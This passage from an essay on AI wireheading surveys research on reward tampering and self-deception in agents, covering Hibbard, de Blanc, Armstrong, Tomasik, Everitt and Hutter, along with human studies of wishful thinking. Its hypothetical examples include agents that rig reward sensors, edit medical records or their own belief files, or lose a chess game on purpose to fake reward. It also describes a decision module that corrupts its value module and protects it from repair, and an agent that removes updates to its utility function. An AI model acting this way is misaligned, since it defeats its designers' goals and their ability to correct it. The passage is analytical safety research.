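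In the two toy worlds, the descriptions are short phrases and there are only three environment variables to choose from. The utility function of the agent that tracks r mentions "the environment variable that is not observed", which works because exactly one variable fits. If there were two unobserved variables, or none, the utility function would have no clear meaning.

Hibbard's more realistic example is a utility of 1 "when John Smith is healthy". The agent has to find John Smith in its model, then find the part that represents his health. If it finds no match, it either fails or keeps learning in case a match appears later. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write flexible descriptions that the agent can match to its model.

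A wrong match could be worse than no match. In the light example, the description "the environment variable that is observed" is supposed to match the light. Suppose it matches the agent's picture of the light instead. The agent can then place any bet and use the box to show itself a picture that agrees. It scores 1 at every step, compared with the 0.875 it could get by looking at the actual light. Similarly, if "health" matches an entry in John Smith's medical records, the agent can score very well by editing the records. In both cases the agent's model could be perfectly accurate, and the only mistake is in which part of the model the utility function refers to.

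### When the model changes

A correct match may not last, because the agent keeps learning. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered an agent whose programmers have written a utility function "by hand" for a model they understand. If the agent replaces its model with a better one, its goal may refer to things the new model doesn't contain. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an *ontology* is the set of things that exist according to a model.

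In the paper's example, an agent starts with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't fundamental and may not appear in the model at all. Although the agent now understands the world better, its goal is no longer well defined.

One way to avoid the crisis is to define utility by what the agent perceives, as AIXI does with its reward, because the agent's possible perceptions stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the designers care about the world and the agent may manipulate whatever system sends the reward. Defining utility by observations also gives the agent a reason to use the delusion box. Defining it by a model removes that reason, but the utility function may no longer apply when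 the model changes.

De Blanc proposes translating the old utility function into the new model using a map φ, which gives each state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old one. The agent can then score a state of the new model by translating it and applying the old utility function.

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a second map, from the old model to the new one. A good pair of maps lets the agent use either model in place of the other. Translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back should give almost the same answer as predicting directly in the new model. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match after translation. De Blanc searches for the pair of maps that minimizes the total difference between these predictions.

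De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent thinks that the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand in the one at the right end. It then learns that there are five. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. The best result from ten runs of the search matched the new cells to the old ones like this:

| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model |
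|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The right end keeps its utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as most people would expect. But this goal is easy to translate, because the agent can see when it has reached the right end. If the original goal had been to stand in the second cell, the same map would have given the new second cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, and it's hard to say whether the designers would have wanted that. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones.

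More recently, Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, studied when a concept in one model is sure to have a counterpart in another. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. They assume that each agent's hidden variables account for all the connections between separate parts of the observations, so that once an agent knows these variables, one part gives it no further information about another. Under this assumption, they prove that the second agent's hidden variables are guaranteed to determine the first agent's exactly when each part of the observations alone is enough to work out the first agent's. An approximate version holds when the conditions are nearly true.

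Temperature is one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples. In a gas at equilibrium, distant regions have the same temperature, so measuring any one of them is enough. Once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one region reveals nothing more about another. De Blanc's agent may therefore be able to keep its goal even though atoms have disappeared from its model. Health looks harder, since a photograph and a blood test reveal different things about John Smith and neither settles whether he is healthy. Even where Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees that a translation exists, someone still has to find it.

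### Hibbard's later replies

Hibbard argues that wrong models cause failures much simpler than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer, so every design needs a good model anyway. This is a fair reply about errors that lead to bad predictions, but an agent can match its utility function to the wrong part of its model and still predict well. An agent that pursues John Smith's medical records can predict the records, the doctors and John Smith himself very well, so learning more about the world may never correct the mistake.

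*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* also accepts that a learned model is an approximation even when it contains no serious errors, because the agent has a limited history and limited computing power. The utility function computed from it therefore only approximates what the designers wanted. Hibbard proposes that the agent keep updating both the model and the utility function. But the agent may see that an updated utility function would lead it to act against its current one, which gives it a reason to remove the updates. Hibbard had argued in 2012 that agents won't choose to change their utility functions, and here the agent would have the same motive to keep a function that needs changing.

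In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), Hibbard agreed that any written summary of human values "would certainly be inaccurate". He compared the problem to automatic language processing, where programs that learned from large amounts of real text did better than the rules linguists had spent generations writing. Earlier in the exchange, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, had said that even "learn human values and maximize that" seemed very hard to specify as a utility function. Hibbard admitted that he had no proof of a solution. *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) similarly argues that building in a utility function by hand for complex goals in general is extremely difficult or impossible, so any agent that pursues such goals will need a learned one.

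Hibbard's alternative is a two-stage agent. The first stage observes people and learns a model of the world that includes them, but it doesn't act. The second stage acts, and it gets its utility function by asking the simulated people in the model to rate possible futures from 0 to 1. Nobody has to define health, because the simulated John Smith can say how satisfied he would be. Hibbard (2019) later explained in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* that the agent would relearn its model and people's values periodically, perhaps at every step.

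This makes the agent's behaviour depend even more on the quality of its model. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) discusses an agent that might change people's values to make them easier to satisfy. Hibbard's remedy is to give no value to past actions that did this, but it works only if the agent's model generalises correctly from past actions to future ones. Hibbard found it hard to imagine a proof that the model would do so, and suggested that designers may have to settle for statistical confidence.

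The two-stage agent still needs some hand-written specifications. Its designers must list the people whose values count, and the agent must find each of them, including John Smith, in its model.

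## The cleaning robot: when an agent gains by changing its beliefs

Hibbard's agents gained nothing from false beliefs about the world, because they scored each action with the model they had when they chose it. An agent that scores its later beliefs may gain from making them false. A hypothetical robot that looks after a single room shows when this can happen.

The robot assigns a probability of 0.3 to the room being clean. Its camera reads either "clean" or "dirty" and is right 95% of the time. The robot can clean the room, which carries a utility penalty of 0.1 and leaves the room clean with probability 0.95. It can also use a sticker that makes the camera always read "clean", with no penalty. Or it can open the file that holds its beliefs and set the probability of a clean room to 1. It takes one of these actions, then looks through the camera once and updates its belief.

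As with the chess player, the designers could score the camera reading (1 for "clean"), the state that the robot's present model predicts, or the robot's later belief. If they score the later belief, the score depends on whether the robot remembers the sticker.

| Action | Camera reading | State predicted by present model | Later belief, sticker remembered | Later belief, sticker forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
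| Clean the room | 0.805 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Use the sticker | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.89 |
| Edit the belief to 1 | 0.32 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |

After cleaning, the camera reads "clean" if the room is clean and the camera is right, or if the room is dirty and the camera is wrong. The probability is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and subtracting the 0.1 penalty for cleaning leaves 0.805. The sticker guarantees a "clean" reading, so a robot that scores the reading prefers the sticker. But the sticker doesn't clean the room, so a robot that scores the room's predicted state prefers to clean.

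A robot that remembers the sticker learns nothing from the camera, because the reading would have been "clean" anyway. Its belief stays at 0.3. A robot that has forgotten the sticker takes the reading as honest and applies Bayes' rule:

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.285 / 0.32 ≈ 0.89

This beats cleaning only narrowly. If cleaning reduced utility by less than about 0.06, the forgetful robot would clean. Editing doesn't depend on such details, and its effect lasts. Once the robot assigns a dirty room a probability of 0, Bayes' rule can only multiply that 0, so no number of "dirty" readings can raise it.

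### Why a Bayesian can't plan to fool itself

The robot that remembers the sticker is an example of a general result about Bayesian agents, meaning agents that always update by Bayes' rule. Let P(s | a) be the agent's present belief that state s will hold if it takes action a. Let P(o | a) be the probability that it will then observe o, and P(s | a, o) what it will believe after seeing o. Its expected later belief is

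Σ P(o | a) × P(s | a, o)

where the sum runs over all possible observations. By the definition of conditional probability, each term equals P(s, o | a), the probability that s and o both occur. Some observation has to occur, so adding these terms over every o gives P(s | a). The expected later belief therefore equals the present belief, given the action.

Suppose the robot just looks at the room. It has a 32% chance of seeing "clean", which would raise its belief to 0.89, and a 68% chance of seeing "dirty", which would lower it to about 0.02. Its average belief after looking is 0.32 × 0.89 + 0.68 × 0.02, or 0.3 again. Looking a second time whenever the first reading is bad doesn't raise the average either, because the same equation applies to the second look.

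Actions can still raise the expected belief by changing the room. Cleaning raises it from 0.3 to 0.95, which is the kind of influence the designers want.

The proof assumes that the agent knows what it did, updates correctly and changes its beliefs in no other way, so the agent can deceive itself only if at least one of these conditions fails.

Once the robot forgets the sticker, it updates with different probabilities from the ones it used to plan. While planning, it knows that the reading will be "clean". Afterwards, it believes that a dirty room would have produced that reading only 5% of the time. But forgetting the sticker may not be enough if the robot knows its own habits. To deceive itself reliably, it must also forget that it tends to use stickers. If it suspects, with a probability of just 2.3%, that it used a sticker and forgot, a "clean" reading raises its belief that the room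 is clean only to 0.85, and the advantage over cleaning disappears.

The robot doesn't need a sticker if its update rule is faulty. Suppose it accepts "clean" readings but dismisses "dirty" ones as camera errors. Looking once then raises its expected belief that the room is clean from 0.3 to 0.32 × 0.89 + 0.68 × 0.3 = 0.49. Even a dirty room produces a "clean" reading one time in twenty, so if the robot keeps looking, it will eventually become almost certain that the room is clean.

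If the robot can edit the file that stores its beliefs, those beliefs no longer have to depend on evidence. The same equation also applies to an agent that learns its values from a judge, and designers can use it there as a rule for which actions to allow.

### When a robot prefers not to know

The result concerns the average belief, so it guarantees that looking leaves the average score unchanged only if the score rises in proportion to belief. Suppose the designers square the robot's belief. Without looking, the robot scores 0.3² = 0.09. If it looks, it scores 0.89² about a third of the time and almost nothing otherwise, which averages 0.25, so it gains by looking even if it never uses the information. If the designers use the square root instead, the robot scores 0.55 without looking and averages 0.40 if it looks, so it does better by not looking. In general, looking raises the average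 score if the graph of score against belief curves upwards, lowers it if the graph curves downwards, and is always neutral only if the graph is a straight line.

Few designers would take the square root of a belief, but many might use a threshold. For example, the robot could score 1 if it considers the room at least 25% likely to be clean, and 0 otherwise. If it leaves the camera alone, it scores 1 only when the reading is "clean", which happens 32% of the time. Cleaning guarantees the 1 but subtracts 0.1, leaving 0.9. With the sticker, its belief stays at 0.3, above the threshold, so it scores 1.

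This robot remembers the sticker, updates correctly and has no false beliefs. It avoided evidence rather than deceiving itself, but the room is as dirty as before. So a designer who has ruled out forgetting, faulty updates and editing still has to check the shape of the scoring function.

### Which part of the agent could go wrong?

So far the robot has been a single thing with beliefs, but a real program would have parts. Stuart Armstrong, in *Superintelligence and wireheading*, divides an agent into five modules. In the cleaning robot, they would work like this:

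- I interprets the evidence and estimates that the room is clean with probability 0.3.
- S suggests plans, such as cleaning or using the sticker.
- P predicts what each plan would lead to.
- V gives each prediction a value.
- D decides, normally by picking the plan with the highest value.

The forgotten sticker fools I, which outputs 0.89 for a room that is probably dirty. If V scores P's prediction about the room, the mistake causes harm in the next round, when P starts from a false estimate and the robot sees no need to clean. If V scores I's later output instead, the robot's plan aims to fool I.

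Armstrong is more interested in what happens when one module becomes much more capable than the others. That module's rules of thumb might then break down. A prediction module with a rough model of what a human is, and enough power to search for matches, might find humans everywhere and predict that rocks and waterfalls will answer questions. An agent with such a module would be mostly useless. If V broke down like this while the other modules still worked, the agent would competently pursue nearly random goals.

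The more serious case is a module that starts to pursue its own goal. D's job is to choose plans that V rates highly. If D became good at predicting V, it could choose actions that make V give inflated ratings in future, or rewire V directly. D would then have a reason to protect V from repair. The agent as a whole would wirehead even though its utility function is about the world.

A reader of the post asked why anyone would train D on the quality of future decisions rather than the present one, which seems to be the central question. If D's only task is to find the plan that V rates highest now, sabotaging V tomorrow doesn't improve today's rating. D gains from sabotage only if its training rewards the total of V's ratings over time. Such training would recreate, inside the agent, the problem of scoring later beliefs. The reader also doubted that S, P or I would try to acquire resources,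 as Armstrong suggests they might, since V would have to approve any such plan. If one module is replaced and another no longer works well with the replacement, the reader would call that an ordinary engineering fault rather than wireheading.

### Would an agent choose to deceive itself?

Tomasik (2014) argues that most agents wouldn't wirehead, either because they don't know how or because they understand what they would lose. Animals mostly don't know how. No nerve runs from the parts of the brain that make decisions to the connections that store beliefs, so an animal fleeing a predator can't decide to believe that it is relaxing on a beach. People can change their beliefs indirectly, by joining a cult because they expect its members to convince them, or by turning to a favourite news source to debunk a troubling fact.

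These indirect methods depend on one of the same failures as the robot's method. If someone knows in advance that the cult will persuade them whether or not its teachings are true, being persuaded is no evidence for its teachings, and a careful reasoner would discount it. The plan works only because people forget why they joined, or find a warm welcome more convincing than they should.

According to Tomasik, an agent that understands its own workings will refuse to distort its beliefs and values if it judges actions by the ones it has now, but may distort them if it judges by the ones it will have later. Tomasik therefore wants to keep the part of an agent that forms beliefs out of reach of the part that chooses actions. An AI that improves itself can't keep its belief module fixed, so it would have to judge each proposed change with the unmodified version. Tomasik calls the argument speculative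 and mentions having heard of real AIs that wireheaded themselves.

In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Anja Heinisch compares agents whose utility function may change. One judges the whole future by its present function, another judges each step by the function it will have at that step, and a third judges everything by its final function. Heinisch offers each of them the Simpleton Gambit, in which an agent gives up its freedom to act in return for maximum utility.

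The agent that uses its final function always accepts, because everything is perfect according to that function. The agent that judges step by step weighs a loss now against a gain later. If it loses 2 units of utility now by accepting, and its utility rises from 0.6 to 1 on every later step, it accepts when more than five steps remain. Heinisch compares this choice to that of people who choose bliss over the power to shape their future, and tentatively prefers this agent to the other two.

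The agent that uses its present function, at least as Heinisch defines it, mistakenly plans as if it would keep that function. A reader illustrated the mistake with a game in which an agent picks a letter twice. AA is worth 10, AB −1, BA 0 and BB 1. Between the two choices, a program swaps the values of AA and AB in the agent's memory. An agent that ignores the coming swap picks A, aiming for AA. Its altered successor then picks B, producing AB, which the original agent values at −1. An agent that foresees the swap picks B first, because its successor will then choose BB, which is worth 1 by the original values.

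Other comments led to a fourth agent, which keeps its present values but correctly predicts that a different function may guide its later choices. This agent refuses the Gambit, and it seems to be the one designers should want. The cleaning robot needs the same combination. Suppose it cares about how many rooms will be clean next month. Editing its belief will look harmless if it assumes it would go on cleaning afterward, but very bad if it predicts that it would stop once it was certain the rooms were clean.

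The number that guides the robot's choice exists before the robot acts. When a robot that scores the predicted state considers editing its belief, it computes 0.3 for that option, and making some later number larger doesn't change this. This answers an objection from the same discussion that any real machine has to compute some number and act on it, and so will always prefer to change the number. That objection would apply to all these agents. It does hold for a machine with a part like Armstrong's D, if training has taught that part to pursue high ratings over time.

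### People who gain from hope

People can't edit their beliefs directly, but they do seem to gain from some of them, because looking forward to a good outcome is pleasant in itself. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) builds an economic model around this fact. In the model, how well off a person feels at any moment depends partly on the future they expect. Hope therefore makes people feel better immediately, but it also leads to worse decisions, because people act on what they believe. For example, a person who enjoys expecting to be rich also saves as if they will be.

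A person's well-being W is the average, over T periods, of how well off they feel:

W = E[(1/T) × Σ Ê_t(U)]

U is the utility of the person's whole life. Ê_t is the expectation at time t under the person's own beliefs, and E is the expectation under the true probabilities. The optimal beliefs maximize W, but they can't be completely fanciful. For example, someone without a lottery ticket isn't allowed to believe that they will win.

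Brunnermeier and Parker argue that people are usually better off with some optimism than with fully accurate beliefs. A person with accurate beliefs makes the best decision available. Small changes to that decision make almost no difference to the outcome, just as a short step from the top of a rounded hill loses almost no height. A slightly optimistic belief therefore makes the outcome only very slightly worse, while the pleasure of anticipation grows in proportion to the optimism.

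In a made-up example, a worker has a 50% chance of a bonus worth 1. Believing the probability is b gives the worker anticipation worth b, but the worker then spends too freely and loses 2 × (b − 0.5)². Raising b from 0.5 to 0.51 adds 0.01 and loses only 0.0002. The best belief is 0.75, which adds 0.25 and loses 0.125. Complete certainty adds 0.5 and loses 0.5, so it is no better than believing the true probability.

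The model produces some familiar behaviour. Investors overestimate the return on what they hold, and they buy assets that resemble lottery tickets even when these lose money on average. In one example, identical people trade an asset that pays off with probability 0.75, but none of them believes that figure. At the market price, 78% of them put the probability at 0.82 and buy the asset, while the other 22% put it at 0.38 and bet against it. In another example, people expect too much income and spend too much when young. On average, they earn less each year than they expected, and they think they have been unlucky.

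This doesn't violate the proof about Bayesian agents, because people in the model don't choose their beliefs. A process that Brunnermeier and Parker describe as hard-wired and subconscious sets the probabilities once. The person doesn't know that this process exists and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule from then on. People expect their beliefs to stay the same on average, but under the true probabilities they tend to become less optimistic about their income.

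For the same reason, people in the model can be better off without some information but would never choose to avoid it. Someone expecting birthday presents may enjoy imagining them more than knowing what they are. But a person who takes their own beliefs at face value sees no benefit in staying ignorant.

The model includes the harm from bad decisions but not from disappointment. Zeckhauser and Viscusi (2025), in *Managed Expectations Theory*, propose that people judge an outcome partly by how likely they had thought it was. If so, high hopes could make failure more painful, and some people would be better off expecting the worst.

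### Wishful thinking in the laboratory

Field studies suggest that people believe comforting things, but they rarely show that people believe them because they are comforting. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, tested this directly in five experiments with 1,714 people. Participants had to identify which of two kinds of pattern was on a screen, and could earn a bonus for being right. If one of the two kinds appeared, the participant had a one-third chance of an electric shock or a loss of money within about eight seconds, whatever they answered.

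The best strategy was simply to report the pattern as accurately as possible. A wishful thinker would instead tend to see the harmless pattern, and so would be less accurate when the threatening one appeared. The experimenters varied which pattern carried the threat, so a general tendency to see one of them couldn't explain the difference. These are the results of the first four experiments:

| Participants | Task | Threat | Drop in accuracy on threatening patterns |
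|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Judge the tilt of a pattern flashed for 0.15 seconds | Electric shock | 4.1 percentage points |
| 221 | The same | Loss of money | 16.5 points |
| 426 | Judge whether eight patterns came from a left- or right-leaning set | Loss of money | 4.3 points |
| 407 | Judge whether most of 100 dots are red or blue | Loss of money | 8.5 points |

Across all participants, accuracy averaged 78.1% for harmless patterns and 69.8% for threatening ones. The gap was larger when the pattern was harder to read. In the shock experiment, it was about 8 percentage points for the hardest patterns and about 2.5 for the others.

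The shock experiment also tested the equation for Bayesian beliefs. Half the patterns were shock patterns, so a Bayesian's average belief in having seen one should be 50%. Engelmann and colleagues found 48.57%. The gap is small but statistically significant, and it favors the more comforting belief. These participants had no sticker to forget, so the error presumably arose in how they read or weighed the evidence.

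The team also checked some less interesting explanations. The 81% of participants who correctly said that their answers didn't control the losses showed about as much wishful thinking as the rest, so a misunderstanding about this probably doesn't explain the effect. If fear had just made people careless, accuracy without any threat should have been clearly higher than the average of the two threat conditions, but it was only slightly higher in one experiment and almost identical in another.

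The results give less support to Brunnermeier and Parker's prediction that people will deceive themselves less when mistakes are more expensive. In the first three experiments, raising the bonus for a correct answer by a factor of up to 200 didn't reduce wishful thinking. With the larger bonus, people took longer and reported concentrating harder, but their accuracy didn't improve. In the second experiment, the bias cost about £0.87 in expectation on threatening patterns with the high bonus. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made participants more anxious but had no significant effect on the bias.

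Larger bonuses reduced wishful thinking only when effort could produce better evidence. When participants could count the dots, a higher bonus reduced wishful thinking among those who sometimes did. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that people can deceive themselves freely within the limits the evidence allows, but not beyond them. The results don't rule out every version of the trade-off, because a subconscious process might have adapted to the stakes of ordinary life rather than to bonuses in an experiment.

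The fifth experiment described the same possible earnings either as losses or as gains. Wishful thinking was about 14 points when participants could lose money. When they could gain money, the effect reversed, and they were about 5 points more accurate on patterns that brought no gain. This may explain why earlier laboratory studies, which mostly offered prizes, found so little wishful thinking. It also suggests that relief from fear drives the bias more than the pleasure of hope, although some participants may have reported the disappointing pattern as a kind of insurance.

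Another account holds that people can think wishfully even when their Bayesian calculations are correct, because having a goal gives them feelings that favour it and they treat those feelings as evidence. Borghi and Shankar (2025), in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, re-analysed three experiments behind the idea, and the findings held up when they included participants whom the original study had excluded for failing attention checks. They couldn't fully reproduce a later experiment because information about its models and code was incomplete. If the account is right, people would resemble a robot that calculates correctly but trusts a second, biased sensor too much, and their beliefs would drift towards what they want.

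### The experience machine

Knowingly choosing a comforting belief is different from slipping into one. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asked readers whether they would plug into a machine for life if it could give them any experience they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years they would come out briefly to choose the next two years of experiences.

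Nozick expected most people to refuse, and gave three reasons. People want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and someone who has spent years in the tank is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality that people haven't made. In a 1989 passage, Nozick describes a man who is happy because he never discovers that his friends mock his work and his children detest him. The man enjoys his life because he thinks they love and admire him, and he wants that to be true.

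In the terms of the cleaning robot, this man scores states rather than later beliefs. Tomasik makes the comparison explicit with a machine that would make its user believe that their family and the whole world were perfectly happy. The machine would satisfy the part of the user's utility function that concerns their own happiness. But the user refuses to enter because, by their present beliefs, it would do nothing for their children or friends, even though they would have no complaints once inside.

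Philosophers have since asked whether people refuse for this reason. They might instead distrust the machine, worry about those they would leave behind, or prefer the life they already have. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reviews two attempts to find out. In one, Felipe De Brigard told people that they were already in a machine and could leave it. When their real life would be in a maximum-security prison, 87% preferred to stay, but only 50% did when they would be a millionaire in Monaco. In this setup, though, a preference for the familiar would be a reason to stay in the machine.

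Dan Weijers avoided this by asking about a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without knowing it. In his studies, 16% of 79 people would plug into Nozick's original machine, but 54.5% of 82 people said that Boris should choose his machine. Weijers concluded that refusals to plug into Nozick's machine give little reason to think that anything besides pleasure matters to a person.

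Rowland points out that Boris's life in the machine was also far more enjoyable than his real one. Someone could value reality and still think so much extra pleasure outweighs it. De Brigard's figures fit this reading too, since the machine became less popular as the real alternative improved. Rowland therefore repeated the survey with 81 people but made the two lives equally happy and equally long. This time 73 of them (90%) said Boris should choose reality.

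Because happiness is equal in both cases, this tests whether reality counts at all, and even a slight preference for reality would produce the result. Weijers's survey suggests that many people would give up reality for a sufficiently better time, so they seem to value both the world and how it feels to them. The survey also had no box for "it makes no difference", although only one of the 73 said they would have ticked it. Of the eight people who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought that life in the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

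## The chess player: learning a utility function from a judge

The cleaning robot's designers could specify how much a clean room was worth. Designers who can't specify their goal this way usually need a judge to reward the agent, which gives a capable agent a reason to rig the judge's signal. Everitt and Hutter proposed removing that reason by having the agent treat each reward as evidence about a utility function that the judge knows and the agent doesn't. The agent then tries to maximize that function. This approach, called value learning, goes back to Dewey's 2011 paper.

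### The reward as evidence

In the model, the chess player takes a single action a, which leads to a state s. The state includes both the position on the board and the condition of the agent's reward sensor. The judge's verdict then reaches the agent like this:

- The judge applies the *true utility function*, u*, to the state.
- The result, u*(s), is the *inner reward*, which the agent never sees.
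- The sensor applies a *delusion function*, d, to the inner reward. A working sensor leaves the number alone, while a rigged one might turn every number into 1.
- The agent receives the *observed reward*, r = d(u*(s)).

The agent has two sets of beliefs. B contains its predictions about the world, including which reward it will observe in each state. C contains its beliefs about the judge, and C(u) is the probability that a candidate function u is the true one. When the agent observes reward r in state s, it discards every candidate that assigns s a different value and scales up the probabilities of the rest so they sum to 1, which gives C(u | s, r).

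The learner's value function can now go next to those of the RL agent and the utility agent:

RL agent: V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r

Utility agent: V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × u(s)

Learner: V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s)

Only the RL agent adds up rewards. The learner adds up utilities, as the utility agent does, and uses r only as evidence, which might seem enough to protect the learner.

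It isn't. Suppose the agent observes a reward of 1. Every candidate that survives gives the state a value of 1, so their average is 1 too. The last two terms of the learner's formula therefore add up to r, and the learner values actions just as the RL agent does. (The two can differ only if the agent expects a reward that none of its candidates could explain.)

### Losing on purpose

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the problem with a player that can reach either a neutral position or a lost one. It is considering two utility functions:

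| Candidate | Neutral position | Lost position | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (the true one) | 0 | −1 | 2/3 |
| u₂ | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

The agent controls both the position and the sensor. If it loses and rigs the sensor to report 1, only u₂ fits the evidence. The agent then becomes certain that the judge wants it to lose, so it values this plan at 1, the maximum. The neutral position is worth 0 under both candidates, whatever the sensor reports. So the agent loses on purpose and fakes the reward, even though it initially thought that losing was probably bad.

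This is the same failure as the cleaning robot's forgotten sticker. The agent plans with B, which predicts that the sensor will report 1 no matter what, but updates with C, which treats the report as a genuine verdict. An agent that learns by watching people or asking them for advice can fail in the same way, because it too may be able to arrange evidence for an easier goal.

### A rule about which actions to allow

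Everitt and Hutter use the disagreement between B and C to detect tampering. They allow an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. Here C(r | s) is the combined probability of all the candidates that give s the value r. It is what the agent would expect to observe if the sensor were honest. In the example, the rule works out as follows:

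| Plan | Chances of observing −1, 0 and 1 | Chances with an honest sensor | Allowed? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral position, honest sensor | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Lose, honest sensor | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | Yes | −1/3 |
| Lose, sensor rigged to report 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | No | 1 |

The agent can no longer choose the rigged plan. Losing honestly is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

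The theorem is that, for any allowed action, the learner's value function becomes

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

The observed reward no longer appears, so the agent can't gain by changing it. The proof starts by replacing B(r | s) with C(r | s) in the learner's formula, which the rule allows. By Bayes' rule, C(r | s) × C(u | s, r) equals C(u) × C(r | s, u), where C(r | s, u) is 1 if u gives s the value r and 0 otherwise. Summing over all rewards leaves C(u), because u gives each state exactly one value.

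The agent expects its belief in each candidate to stay the same on average, like the Bayesian robot that couldn't plan to fool itself. Everitt and Hutter took this principle from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). Armstrong was concerned that agents still learning their values have a reason to manipulate the process. The agent can still learn under this principle. In Everitt and Hutter's analogy, deciding to look in a fridge shouldn't change anyone's mind about whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

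The rule is attractive because the designers only have to get two probabilities from the agent and compare them. They don't need to list the actions that count as tampering or find the sensor inside a neural network.

Giving the agent the final formula directly and dropping the rule would work for a single action, but over many steps C(u) would change as the agent learned, and so would its goal. An agent that judges the future by its present C(u) might try to stop learning, because learning could change that goal. Everitt and Hutter's agent instead scores its actions by what it will believe later. This is normally risky because an agent could push those beliefs in a convenient direction, but the rule prevents that.

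### The experiment and the missing prior

Everitt and Hutter also tried the rule in a small simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five inner states with one of four sensor conditions. The sensor could report the true reward, reverse its sign, always report −3 or always report 3. The simulation had seven possible rewards, from −3 to 3, and ten candidate utility functions. An agent could go straight to any state.

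The RL agent always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at 3. The learner chose only from the allowed states, and under most settings all of these had accurate sensors. States with a reversed sensor usually failed the test because the learner didn't consider a reward and its opposite equally likely.

The learner also had to work out its starting beliefs, C(u), from its predictions about rewards in two states that the experimenters knew were honest. In the chess example, if the agent assigns probability 2/3 to a reward of −1 in an honest lost position, then C(u₁) must be 2/3, because only u₁ gives that reward. An honest neutral position would be useless, since both candidate utility functions give 0 there. Each honest state provides a set of equations, and designers need enough well-chosen states to solve them.

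This tests the calculations more than the assumption behind them. Everitt and Hutter built the agent's reward predictions from a set of beliefs about the same ten functions, so a matching C was certain to exist. A real agent would learn its predictions from experience, and there might be no C that matches them exactly. Then even honest actions could break the rule, and the agent might have no allowed actions left.

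Designers could allow small mismatches, though Everitt and Hutter leave open how much difference this would make. In the chess example, letting the agent shift each probability by 0.05 would be harmless. The agent could raise the chance of seeing a 1 after a loss from 0.33 to 0.38, but losing would then be worth about −0.23, which is still worse than the neutral position. The agent would prefer to lose only if the chance exceeded 0.5. But when two options are nearly equal in value, even a small tolerance could change which one the agent chooses.

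The alternative is to start with C and tell the agent how each sensor condition changes the reward. Everitt and Hutter point out that designers who could do this wouldn't need the rule, because they could have the agent maximize the inner reward directly. They doubt that anyone could specify it properly in most settings.

### Utility functions that endorse delusion

The rule stops an agent from faking evidence about its goal, but some goals reward the faking itself. This matters for hand-written utility functions too, even though they involve no judge. One such goal is Everitt and Hutter's utility function that equals the sensor's reading, which can be written as

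u(s) = d(u′(s))

where u′ is an ordinary chess score and d is the sensor's delusion function. If the agent rigs the sensor to report 1, a lost game has a utility of 1.

This agent scores the states that its present model predicts, and its predictions are accurate, but it still has an incentive to rig the sensor. The mistake is in the designers' rule, which uses the reward after the sensor has altered it. A programmer could easily make this mistake, because a variable called "reward" may be easier to find in the agent's model than the board.

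A utility function that ignores the sensor gives the agent no incentive to rig it, as the theorem about inner states showed. If rigging the sensor can change the utility by at most ε, the incentive is weak. For example, if ε is 0.01 and a win is worth 2 more than a loss, the chess player would give up at most half a percentage point of its chance of winning to rig the sensor.

Everitt and Hutter suggest that one way to get a small ε is for the utility function to score every small piece of the state's description in the same way and add up the results. If the sensor takes up only a few pieces out of thousands, rigging it hardly affects the total. This requires the description to be laid out roughly like the world, and the designers to care about all parts of the world about equally. It might suit a goal such as making many people happy, but not chess, because the board is also a tiny part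 of the world.

A learner avoids both kinds of tampering if all its candidate utility functions ignore the sensor, because any weighted average of them will ignore it too. But if one candidate equals the sensor's report, no reward can be evidence against it, since it always predicts what the agent observes. Everitt and Hutter think such functions might start with too little weight to matter.

In a strict reading of the rule, the agent still can't fake a reward while any candidate that disagrees with the fake has some weight. But the model doesn't allow for errors, so if the sensor accidentally misreported a reward even once, the agent would permanently discard the true utility function. The candidate that equals the sensor's report would survive, and if no others did, the rule would allow the agent to fake every reward from then on.

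### Rewards that are wrong by accident

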